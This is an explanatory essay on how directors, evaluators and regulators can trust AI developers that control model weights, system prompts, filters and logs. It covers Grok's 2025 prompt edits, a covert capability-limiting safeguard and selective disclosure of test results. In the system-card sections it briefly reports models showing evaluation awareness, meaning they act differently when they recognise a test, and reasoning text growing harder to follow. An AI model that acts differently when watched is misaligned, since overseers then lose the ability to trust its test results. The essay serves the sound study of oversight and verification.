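# Trust between AI developers and their overseers when the developer controls the system's internals

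## Who oversees an AI developer and what the developer controls

An AI developer is a company that builds an AI system, including the leaders who make its decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. They train large models, which are programs that produce text or code in response to what a user types. Most of these companies sell access to their models over the internet. Buyers receive the model's answers, but the model itself usually stays on computers the developer controls, where its engineers can inspect, copy and change it.

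Almost everyone else works from the model's answers and what the developer chooses to tell them. This includes the overseers, meaning the directors, safety staff, outside evaluators and regulators who have a duty or a recognised role to check the developer. When a developer tells them that its model is safe, or that a filter is running, the claim may well be true, but the developer holds most of the evidence. This raises the questions of how far an overseer can reasonably rely on a developer's word, why some people close to developers have stopped doing so, and what an overseer can establish without it.

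### The parties

A developer's leaders decide what to train, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. They can in principle see everything, but they depend on summaries from their staff. The directors supervise the leaders but mostly see what the leaders show them.

Safety staff test the system and write up the risks. They see far more of it than a director does, but often only the part they work on, and someone else may make the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public document that accompanies a major release, describes a process in which specialists document their findings, colleagues comment, and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" makes the final determination about risk.

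Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three possible jobs for them: confirming that the developer's own tests were sound, testing the same safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. The developer chooses the timing and depth of the assessment, which the Forum presents as fitting the assessment to the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same practice as a weakness. It says that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. It adds that when a developer grants more access, it does so under contracts that the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and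 the publication of the result.

Governments check whether developers obey the law, and some also test models themselves. A regulator sees what developers must file and whatever else it has the power to demand. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how the state carries out the law will matter across the United States and abroad. The federal government has a testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. An overseer that is independent of the developer may still answer to someone else with an interest in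 the result.

Customers have no formal duty to check anything, but there are many of them and they notice things. They see their own inputs, the model's outputs and the published documents.

### The internals

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside assessors work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reproduced OpenAI's list of what they might use, which is a fair summary of what outsiders normally lack: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the engineers responsible.

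A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A checkpoint (Anthropic's word is "snapshot") is a saved version of the model at one point in its training. A training run produces many checkpoints, which may behave differently. The developer chooses which ones to test and which to release, and customers see only a product name.

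Training data and code determine the model's weights. Anthropic describes its data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A reader can learn from this description what kinds of material were used, but not whether the data included a particular document or the answers to a particular test.

The system prompt is much easier to alter. It is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the developer places before each conversation and that users do not normally see. Developers can edit it to correct a model's behaviour without retraining. Anthropic found that its June 2026 model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and addressed this largely by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. Such a change affects only the services that use that prompt. The Future of Life Institute's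 *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's published prompt updates do not apply to its API, through which other companies build on the model. Of the eight developers the Institute compared, only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts, and Anthropic left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

Safety filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that scan requests or answers for forbidden topics. Fable 5, which anyone can use, has filters for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the same weights with the relevant filters lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's chat apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Without the notice, the user might not detect the switch. A commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the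 forum LessWrong, had been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a research paper, and said its work was good enough that only the notice revealed the change.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety staff read this text for signs that the model is cheating or that it recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The developer decides how much of the text users may read, and further training can make the text harder to follow. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's reasoning was denser and had more jargon than earlier models' reasoning. It also reported that evaluation awareness did not always show up in the reasoning, so even the full text is an incomplete record.

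Monitoring logs record what users asked, what the model did, which alarms went off and how staff responded. A developer relies on these logs to learn about its own failures. If engineers stop keeping some of the logs, an outsider has nothing to compare the remaining ones with.

The last case is internal deployment, which Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines as making a model available exclusively within the company that developed it. The evaluator METR objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that safety policies and outside tests concentrate on the moment before public release. Testing at that moment suits cars and toys, whose main danger is to the buyer, but it misses whatever a model does inside the company beforehand. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos 5 extensively before its release.

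The speeds in this table are rough orders of magnitude, since developers differ and publish little about it.

| Internal | Who can change it | How fast | Would an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training staff | Hours to months | Perhaps a shift in behaviour, rarely the cause |
| Released checkpoint | Staff who run the release | Minutes to hours | Only if the two versions behave differently |
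| Training data and code | Research staff | At the next training run | Hardly ever |
| System prompt | Anyone with permission to edit it | Minutes | If the answers turn odd or the text is readable |
| Safety filters | Safeguards staff | Hours to days | Usually, if users get a notice |
| Written reasoning | Training staff; product staff decide what users see | Weeks for its style, minutes for its display | The display, yes; the style, only with access to the text |
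| Monitoring logs | Security and infrastructure staff | Minutes | No |
| Internal-only models | Research leaders | Any time | No; outsiders may not know the model exists |

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on Elon Musk's social network X. Three episodes involving Grok in 2025 show how quickly a chatbot's standing instructions can change and how outsiders find out.

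In February, X users spotted a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left public. It told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said that a former OpenAI employee at xAI had pushed it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. He took the episode as proof that open prompts work. He had a point in this case, because users could read the instruction itself and did not have to guess at it from Grok's answers.

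The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and users shared screenshots. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* contains the company's full statement. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised modification directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to staff a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person, give the exact wording of the change or explain how the person had bypassed review.

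Grok then cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not yet said whether the two incidents were connected. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reported that the company later attributed the Holocaust answer to the same unauthorised change. That may be right, but nobody outside xAI could test it without the wording of the change.

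By July, xAI had published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, it updated code upstream of Grok, and for 16 hours the update fed the chatbot deprecated instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised, removed the old code and published the new system prompt. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that xAI blamed a prompt describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but that this wording appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. He later added that the refusal in his title may have been a display fault. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the updates.

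Automatic updates would catch honest lapses, but xAI would still control both the running prompt and the published copy, and readers would have no independent way to check that the two match. Grok's failures were also easier to notice because they were lurid and public. An instruction that slightly biased answers in private chats might have lasted much longer.

### Hidden information and hidden action

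Economists distinguish hidden information, where one party knows something the other does not, from hidden action, where one party does something the other cannot observe. In the Grok episodes, the edits were hidden actions until users discovered them. xAI also had hidden information, because it withheld who made the May edit and how.

Fable 5 is a clearer case of hidden action, because the developer disclosed the policy but hid each use of it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against requests that would help build competing frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective by rewriting prompts, by using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal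 activity while it runs) or by a light form of extra training. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The launch post listed the other filters but not this one. Researchers found it in the 319-page card within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported a backlash that included people who usually side with the company. Anthropic told her: "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." By 11 June it had replaced the silent safeguard with a visible one.

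*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that silent safeguards can make filters harder to break, because people who try to break them work by trial and error, and a visible refusal shows them when they have failed. But the post also asks why Anthropic did not then use silent methods against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. Its main objection, which is hard to answer, is that users can't report wrongly blocked requests if they can't see the blocks. Developers use those reports to improve their filters, and without them a filter could widen in scope and no one outside the developer would be able to tell.

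Hidden information and hidden action need different remedies. For hidden information, one look at the right document by somebody competent may be enough. Hidden action can resume the day after an inspection, so the overseer has to keep watching or arrange for the action to leave a trace. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### What "passed our safety tests" has to mean

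Suppose a developer announces that "this model passed our safety tests". A reader will normally assume four things:

1. The model the developer tested is the model it released.
2. The tests were apt, meaning that they measured the danger in question.
3. The developer reported all the results that matter.
4. The safeguards stayed on after the tests.

The sentence can be literally true while any of the four fails, and Anthropic's system card is detailed enough to show how each might.

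Anthropic states that its evaluations used the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Much of its work on biological and chemical weapons instead used an earlier version with its training to refuse harmful requests removed. This included expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous help), trials of how much the model helps people, and some automated tests. Removing that training is sensible when testing what a model can do, since refusals would hide it. But Anthropic adds in a footnote that it did not directly compare this version with the final one and only expects their relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar". Outside checks can have the same gap, as the Frontier Model Forum accepts that an assessor repeating a developer's test may work on a "near-identical" version.

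Aptness is harder to judge from a score. The Forum gives the examples of a hacking exercise that may measure puzzle-solving instead of real offensive skill, and a pathogen quiz that may measure general microbiology. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic reports significant rates of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in Mythos 5. A pass can also be a close call. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, yet called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. In one exercise, six teams used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease, and two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one.

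The third condition fails through selective disclosure, when a developer publishes true results but leaves out others that would change a reader's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. To its credit, it published unwelcome results, including those on suicide and self-harm, but readers cannot tell from the bad results a company publishes how many it withheld. Honest mistakes are also hard to catch from outside. On 25 June Anthropic corrected its account of one capability benchmark because it had described a grading change that it had not applied to the published scores. It is hard to see how anyone without the internal records could have found that error.

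Anthropic rewrote one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after release and, in that case, announced the change publicly. xAI's July update restored old instructions to a running product for 16 hours, apparently by accident. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. This works only if someone outside the developer can find out that an assumption has failed.

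## What trust means when the internals are hidden

An overseer who cannot see inside the developer has to decide whether to act on audit findings that can go out of date within days. Reliance means acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform, whatever the reason for that expectation, as people do with alarm clocks. Trust is a narrower kind of reliance, in which you depend on another party's competence and commitment in a matter where they could let you down. Trustworthiness means deserving trust, and it does not depend on whether anyone trusts the developer. Verification means establishing a claim by evidence that does not rest on the claimant's word.

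A regulator might rely on a developer only because the developer fears a fine. That can be sensible, but a fine stops deterring a developer that is confident nobody will find out, and hidden internals often give it reason to be confident. Philosophers and management researchers disagree about what else an overseer could rely on.

### What there is to rely on besides fear

The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he never walked for their sake. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Her *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) adds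 that people can accept this vulnerability without deciding to and without ever having thought of betrayal, as most chatbot users probably do.

Baier then treats trust as a kind of entrusting. One person leaves something valuable in another's care, and the other has some discretion over how to look after it. A reader of her draft objected that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion. Baier replied that mailboxes in Washington are shut on Inauguration Day, and that a parent trusts the child to do the sensible thing then and bring the letter home.

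Discretion makes trusted people useful, since nobody can write down in advance everything a surgeon should do. But it also lets a careless or ill-meaning surgeon describe whatever happened as an honest judgment, which is why Baier thinks trust exposes people above all to harm they have not noticed yet. Similarly, a developer that loosened a filter to save money could say it was reducing false alarms, and an overseer without the logs would struggle to contradict it.

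Even for Baier, good will is not enough. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. Anthropic's silent safeguard in Fable 5 looks like an example. The company may well have had the public's safety in mind, but its customers had not left it to decide whether to secretly make their answers worse. In her Tanner Lectures, published as *Trust*, Baier names competence alongside good will. So a developer that wants trust in her sense has to be competent and well-meaning, stay within the discretion others have given it, and tell the truth about how it used that discretion.

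The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that trust required less. The research project InterPARES Trust reproduces a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness* that describes trust as "encapsulated interest". In this view, a customer trusts a grocer because the grocer wants to keep the customer's business and so has her own reasons to take the customer's interests seriously. Kant's walk still does not count as a case of trust, since he did not plan it around his neighbours' interests. Hardin's account suits companies well because an overseer can look for the interest without knowing what anyone privately feels. An AI developer would need to show that it has something to lose by letting people down, such as long contracts, subscriptions that customers can cancel, or a licence that a regulator can withdraw.

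Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, reports Laurence Becker's objection that this sort of trust is really just knowledge and power. Farrell thinks Becker over-simplifies considerably. But this account of trust does look fragile when the internals are hidden, because cheating endangers a relationship only if someone notices it, and a developer that isn't caught keeps both its customers and whatever it gained.

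Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman gave the standard account of trust in management research in 1995. They defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They don't count predictability alone as trust, since a person can be predictably selfish. They argue that this willingness comes from beliefs about the other party's ability, its benevolence (whether it wishes the truster well, apart from any profit) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles that the truster accepts). The distinction is useful because a developer can do well on one and badly on another. xAI's July update fed Grok old instructions, which was a failure of ability by the company's account. The complaint about Fable 5's silent safeguard was about integrity, so better engineering would not have resolved it.

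The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks people should aim for trustworthiness rather than more trust. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), she points out that investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted a vaccine that would have protected their children. More trust would have made the first mistake worse. To judge whether someone is trustworthy, others need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. This evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people would fail at once if they didn't hide what they are.

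In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) writes, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." She also warns against inferring trust from behaviour. People who distrust their tap water can buy bottled water, so drinking from the tap is some evidence of trust, but when people have no alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence either way. If rival chatbots hide just as much, then the number of people who use one gives an overseer little evidence of whether they trust its maker. O'Neill would ask a developer to make claims that others can check and to provide someone they can question.

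All four accounts began with trust between people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats as the dominant case. Baier explicitly includes firms and nations. Extending the accounts to companies seems reasonable, with the caveat that a company can replace its leaders quickly, and any good will or integrity an overseer found in them may leave with them.

### Two developers with identical systems

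Suppose two developers, A and B, each deliver an AI system to a hospital. The systems are identical, and outsiders cannot inspect their internals. Both have run for five years without a fault, and both developers have spotless records. A would not cheat, but B would as soon as it was safe, which it never has been so far. Does the hospital, or whoever oversees it, have reason to treat the two developers differently?

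B's motives don't matter for the systems already on the ward. The two systems are identical, so they will behave identically, and B can no longer change the one it supplied. A hospital would gain nothing by throwing out B's system and keeping A's.

However, AI developers usually keep changing a system after they deliver it. They retrain models, edit system prompts and decide which logs to keep. Once B can do any of this, its motives affect what the hospital will get next month, and an overseer who knew about them would give B much less discretion. Baier describes a husband in an old-fashioned marriage who concludes that only fear of punishment keeps his wife to her duties. If he has any sense, she writes, he will reduce her discretion to almost nothing, because she could use whatever remained against him. The example is deliberately unattractive, but the same reasoning applies to B. An overseer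 should let B change as little as possible on its own authority, and should inspect it without warning.

However, the overseer cannot tell from the records which developer is which. Hardin (2004) observes that people in a small, close society cooperate both because they think it right and because their neighbours would punish them if they did not. B has spent five years in such a society, and since either motive would be enough, an onlooker cannot tell from B's cooperation which one explains it.

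Hardin's encapsulated interest also gives little help in telling the two developers apart, since both want to keep the hospital's business and B can cheat without endangering it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman would rightly say that B lacks integrity, but the overseer still has to find that out. Hardin argues in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that people have to use the knowledge they actually have to decide whom to trust, and that repeated dealings are only one source of it. The most useful evidence would come from occasions when the developer believed that nobody was looking. Anthropic's correction of an error in its own benchmark description, which outsiders could hardly have found, is evidence of this kind. It is fairly weak, because a calculating developer might also volunteer small errors so that overseers trust it about large ones.

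The thought experiment favors B by stipulating that the two systems are identical. No real overseer of a sealed system could know this, because B may have had its safe opportunity while building the system.

### How sure an overseer has to be

Diego Gambetta, whom *The practice of trust* quotes, wrote in 1988 that to trust someone is to think it probable enough that they will help us, or at least not harm us, for us to consider cooperating with them. The sociologist James Coleman worked out how probable is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the developer performs, *G* what the overseer gains if it does, and *L* what the overseer loses if it does not. An overseer who declines to rely on the developer gains and loses nothing. Relying on it brings *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero when

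*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

If the loss would be 99 times the gain, *p* has to exceed 0.99. At exactly 0.99, the expected gain and loss cancel out, since 0.99 × 1 equals 0.01 × 99. Even at 0.98, the overseer loses on average as much as it had hoped to gain.

This rule is crude. It assumes that the same party stands to gain and lose, whereas a customer may benefit from an AI system while strangers bear the risk. Nobody can estimate *p* precisely for an AI developer. And *p* may be high because of good will, self-interest or fear, so Coleman's condition is strictly a rule for reliance, and trust is one way of meeting it.

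With a small extension, it does show how the two developers differ. Let *h* be the overseer's confidence that the developer is A, who would not cheat, and let *q* be the probability that a safe opportunity to cheat arises during the period. Leaving honest mistakes aside, the developer will let the overseer down only if it is B and gets a safe opportunity to cheat. The probability of that is (1 − *h*) × *q*, which has to stay below 0.01 in the example.

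| Chance of a safe opportunity to cheat (*q*) | Confidence in the developer's honesty needed (*h*) |
|---|---|
| 2% | Above 50% |
| 5% | Above 80% |
| 10% | Above 90% |
| 50% | Above 98% |
| 100% | Above 99% |

Inspection and monitoring lower *q*, while better knowledge of the people raises *h*. An overseer can be quite unsure about a developer's character if inspection is good, but needs to be nearly certain of it if the only evidence is the developer's word and staff can edit the internals in minutes.

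A clean record is limited evidence that a developer can be trusted. A developer that failed at random one time in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 occasions without a fault, so an overseer needs roughly that many faultless occasions to be fairly confident that the developer fails less than 1% of the time. If the developer knew it was being watched on all 300, the overseer has learned almost nothing about how it behaves when no one is watching.

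### Whether checking makes trust unnecessary

An engineer might reply that overseers should stop guessing at people's motives and look at the system. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. An overseer needs to trust a developer only about claims that the overseer cannot verify.
2. The claims that matter concern the system and the developer's conduct, and the internals contain the evidence that would settle them.
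3. With enough access and good enough tools, the overseer can examine that evidence without relying on the developer's word.
4. So, with enough access and good enough tools, the overseer has no need to trust the developer.

O'Neill would grant the opening premise, since she thinks trust is unnecessary where there is proof. But the internals probably would not settle every claim that matters. Somebody with access can check that a filter is on, but nothing in the internals today can guarantee that the developer will keep a promise to leave it on. An engineer could make part of that promise checkable by building a lock that stops staff from switching the filter off, but somebody at the company would still be able to replace the lock or serve customers from a different machine. The internals also can't show whether the developer has asked the right questions about its system. An overseer might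 confirm every answer in a safety report and never learn of a danger that the report's writers did not think to test for.

Few overseers can examine the evidence for themselves, because few can read a model's weights or audit its code. The rest send someone who can, and that person uses tools that somebody else made.

O'Neill raises this difficulty about oversight in general. She asks whether the auditors who examine accounts and the police who investigate crimes are themselves trustworthy. She thinks that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, and that even elaborate safeguards against betrayal ultimately depend on trusting someone.

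In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Unix co-creator Ken Thompson demonstrated that a program can contain a hidden entrance even if its source code is clean. The entrance can be planted by a corrupted compiler, the tool that translates source code into the form a computer runs. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. An outside assessor who reads an AI developer's source code is in much the same position, because the assessor still depends on the compiler, the chips and whatever program loads the weights, some of which may come from the developer.

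Thompson's attack has a partial remedy. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later showed that an investigator can expose a corrupted compiler by comparing its output with that of a second compiler of unrelated origin. This assumes that the same saboteur did not reach both compilers, which is much easier to accept than the assumption that one particular compiler is uncorrupted. The same idea works for human checkers.

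Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that a developer's claim is true and sends a checker whose test passes every true claim and catches 95% of false ones. If the claim passes, the overseer can be about 99.4% sure of it, which is enough to meet Coleman's condition when the loss is 99 times the gain. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the checker is secretly working for the developer, or is using a corrupted tool, and would pass any claim. A pass then leaves the overseer only about 98.4% sure, and even a perfect test would raise that to only 98.9%. If a second, equally reliable checker also passes the claim, the figure rises to about 99.8%, provided that the two checkers' risks of being corrupted are independent.

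These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the regress is no reason for an overseer to stop checking, even though it shows that checking can't eliminate the need for trust. Instead of relying on one company's honesty, an overseer can rely on how unlikely it is that several unconnected parties have all failed together. The second check is worth much less if the developer pays both checkers and supplies both sets of tools.

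### The case against transparency

O'Neill doubts that overseers only gain from seeing more. She argues that deception is what undermines trust, and that openness ends secrecy without necessarily reducing deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may write less truthfully. For example, employers write bland references, and head teachers write inoffensive but uninformative reports.

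In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that O'Neill underestimated the damage done by demands for transparency. He starts from the fact that much of what experts know is unavailable to outsiders. A skilled paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby is ill and may be unable to say how. If experts have to justify what they do to people without their training, some will invent acceptable reasons afterwards, which is the deception that worried O'Neill. The damage is greater when overseers can check those reasons independently, because experts then have to give up courses of action they cannot justify in public. Eventually they may adopt the measure the public uses to judge them as their own goal.

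Nguyen gives two examples of this. Congressional critics accused the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds American artists, of wasting money on plays with poor box-office returns. Outsiders could understand box-office returns but could not tell a sincere judgment of artistic merit from favouritism. The US State Department rated other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing.

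At an AI company, a safety researcher who has worked with a model for months may feel that something is wrong with it before she can point to a failed test. If her managers have to defend each release with published scores, they may learn to discount her concerns, and she may stop raising them. Developers also have an incentive to disclose less. Readers found Fable 5's silent safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the system card, and a developer that saw the backlash might make its own card vaguer.

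Nguyen himself supplies several good replies. He accepts Jeremy Bentham's view that power corrupts and that the public has reason to watch the powerful. He says surveillance is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased, the overseers are careful, and the stakes are high. His most sympathetic examples are small or vulnerable bodies, very unlike a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release. One is a university support programme for gay and transgender students that had to explain itself to administrators who did not share its members' experience.

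Nguyen's argument is mainly against transparency to the general public. Experts reviewing other experts' work do less harm because they are less likely to misunderstand it. O'Neill similarly proposes "intelligent accountability", in which institutions answer to independent people with the time and experience to judge the evidence. Nguyen warns that expert review reduces the harm without removing it, since each expert knows only part of a field. It also requires the public to trust the experts, which again raises the question of who checks them.

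O'Neill's evidence that transparency erodes trust is weaker than her argument. She points out that polls recorded falling trust while Britain was demanding more audits and openness. But the two trends could have coincided for other reasons, and in the same lectures she says that such polls are poor evidence that people really trust less. By 2009 she was saying that audits can work as incentives, because managers know that a bad one has consequences, and that hardly anyone wanted to abolish financial audits.

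Baier offers a test for which secrets a developer may decently keep. She proposes that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that one party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about that reliance. Relying on the other's fear or ignorance usually fails this test, while relying on a shared concern for a common good usually passes. She allows some ignorance, such as citizens not knowing what intelligence officers keep secret, because knowing about the arrangement does not weaken their trust in it. A developer that tells users it has a biology filter but won't explain exactly how it works could pass for the same reason. Fable 5's silent safeguard depended on users not noticing when it was at work, and it did not last once they learned of the policy.

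### What remains to be trusted after a successful check

Suppose that on a Monday, a competent evaluator with full access confirms that a developer's biology filter is running on every server and blocks what it should. The overseer no longer has to take the developer's word that the filter was working that day.

The overseer still has to trust the evaluator and assume that the evaluator's tools were sound. It also has to trust the developer not to change the system after the check, unless something monitors the system from then on. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the program it is running, can reduce this reliance on the developer, though the overseer then relies on the chip's maker. Somebody also chose to have the biology filter checked. If the developer influenced that choice, an accurate result could still amount to selective disclosure.

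Checking helps least with decisions that nobody has foreseen. Eventually a model will do something that no test covered, and a few people at the company will have to decide whether to switch it off, whom to tell and what to write down. An overseer can check afterwards what they did, if the logs survive. At the time, the overseer depends on their competence and on whether they care about the people at risk. Baier holds that a husband who leaves his wife any discretion has to trust her and cannot rely on her fear of penalties alone. An overseer could avoid relying on such trust only by leaving the developer no discretion, and would then have to run the system itself.

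## What a developer's own statements can prove

Most overseers get a system card, a blog post or a letter whose contents the developer chose, instead of the thorough check that an evaluator with full access could make. To judge how much such a document proves, they have to ask what the developer would have published if the results had been worse.

### One good result out of how many?

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is safe. The developer runs a test that safe systems pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones pass 30% of the time. It has promised to publish the result whatever happens, and the system passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the system is safe:

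(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Suppose the developer ran five independent tests of this kind and published only the best result. The overseer will see a pass unless the system failed all five. A safe system fails all five about once in 100,000 times. An unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it passes at least once 83% of the time. Replacing 0.9 and 0.3 in the formula with 0.99999 and 0.83 gives about a 55% probability that the system is safe. The developer's published statement is the same, and true, whether it ran one test or five, but when it picked the best of five, the statement is very little evidence of safety.

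| Tests run, with only the best published | Belief in safety after a published pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 51% |

A reader who has not heard about the other four tests will still put the probability that the system is safe at 75%. Knowing those results would change the estimate to above 99% if the system passed all five tests, or to about 0.1% if it passed only the published one.

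The example assumes that the tests are independent, which makes selection look as harmful as it can be. If all five had the same blind spot, an unsafe system that passed one would pass them all, and the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them. Real tests probably fall between these extremes. A developer can also select results without bad intentions, as when an engineer reruns a test after a bad score because she suspects a bug, then stops when the score looks right.

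### How to read silence

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) argued that this kind of selection ought to defeat itself, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News* respectively. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

Imagine ten developers whose systems each have a different whole-number safety score from 1 to 10. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it. At first, overseers assume that a developer that says nothing has the average score, 5.5, so developers with a 6 or better publish theirs. The silent ones now average 3, which gives the developers at 4 and 5 a reason to publish. The average drops to 2, the developer at 3 publishes, and then the developer at 2 does. Only the worst is left, and overseers can correctly read its silence as a score of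 1. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, overseers could do without disclosure laws and assume the worst of any developer that kept quiet.

The argument needs several premises. Overseers have to know that the developer has the information. Publishing it has to cost nothing, and what the developer publishes has to be true. Overseers also have to conclude from silence that the information is unfavorable, and respond in a way that hurts the developer.

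The accounting theorist Ronald Dye removed the first premise in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). He showed that if receivers can't tell whether a sender has anything to disclose, a sender with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Suppose that half of 100 systems are safe, and that developers have decisive test results for 50 of them. They publish the 25 good results and withhold the 25 bad ones. Of the 75 systems without a published result, 25 are safe but untested, so silence lowers an overseer's belief that a system is safe only from 50% to 33%. If developers had tested 90 of the 100, silence would lower it to 9%. An overseer can therefore learn a lot by getting a developer to state whether it ran a particular test, even if the developer won't give the result.

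For AI developers, this premise fails most clearly when outsiders don't know that a model exists, or can't tell whether the developer thought of a particular test. It holds better for a flagship product, which everyone assumes the company has tested in some way.

Publishing can also do harm. Details of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, so an honest developer might withhold them. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later paper on the same theory, points out that the 1981 result depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. When nobody outside can check a score, a developer with a bad system could copy the report of a developer with a good one. Many customers also choose a model because it writes good code, and never notice whether it came with a safety report. An AI developer's silence is therefore still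 usually a bad sign, but seldom as bad a sign as the theory implies.

### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

In 2025 researchers had an unusual chance to study selection in practice, on a leaderboard called Chatbot Arena. Its operator, LMArena, shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same question and asks them to vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores.

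In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and counted the unreleased models that companies were testing under false names. They attributed 27 to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Including a separate leaderboard for images raised Meta's count to 43. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they never released. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

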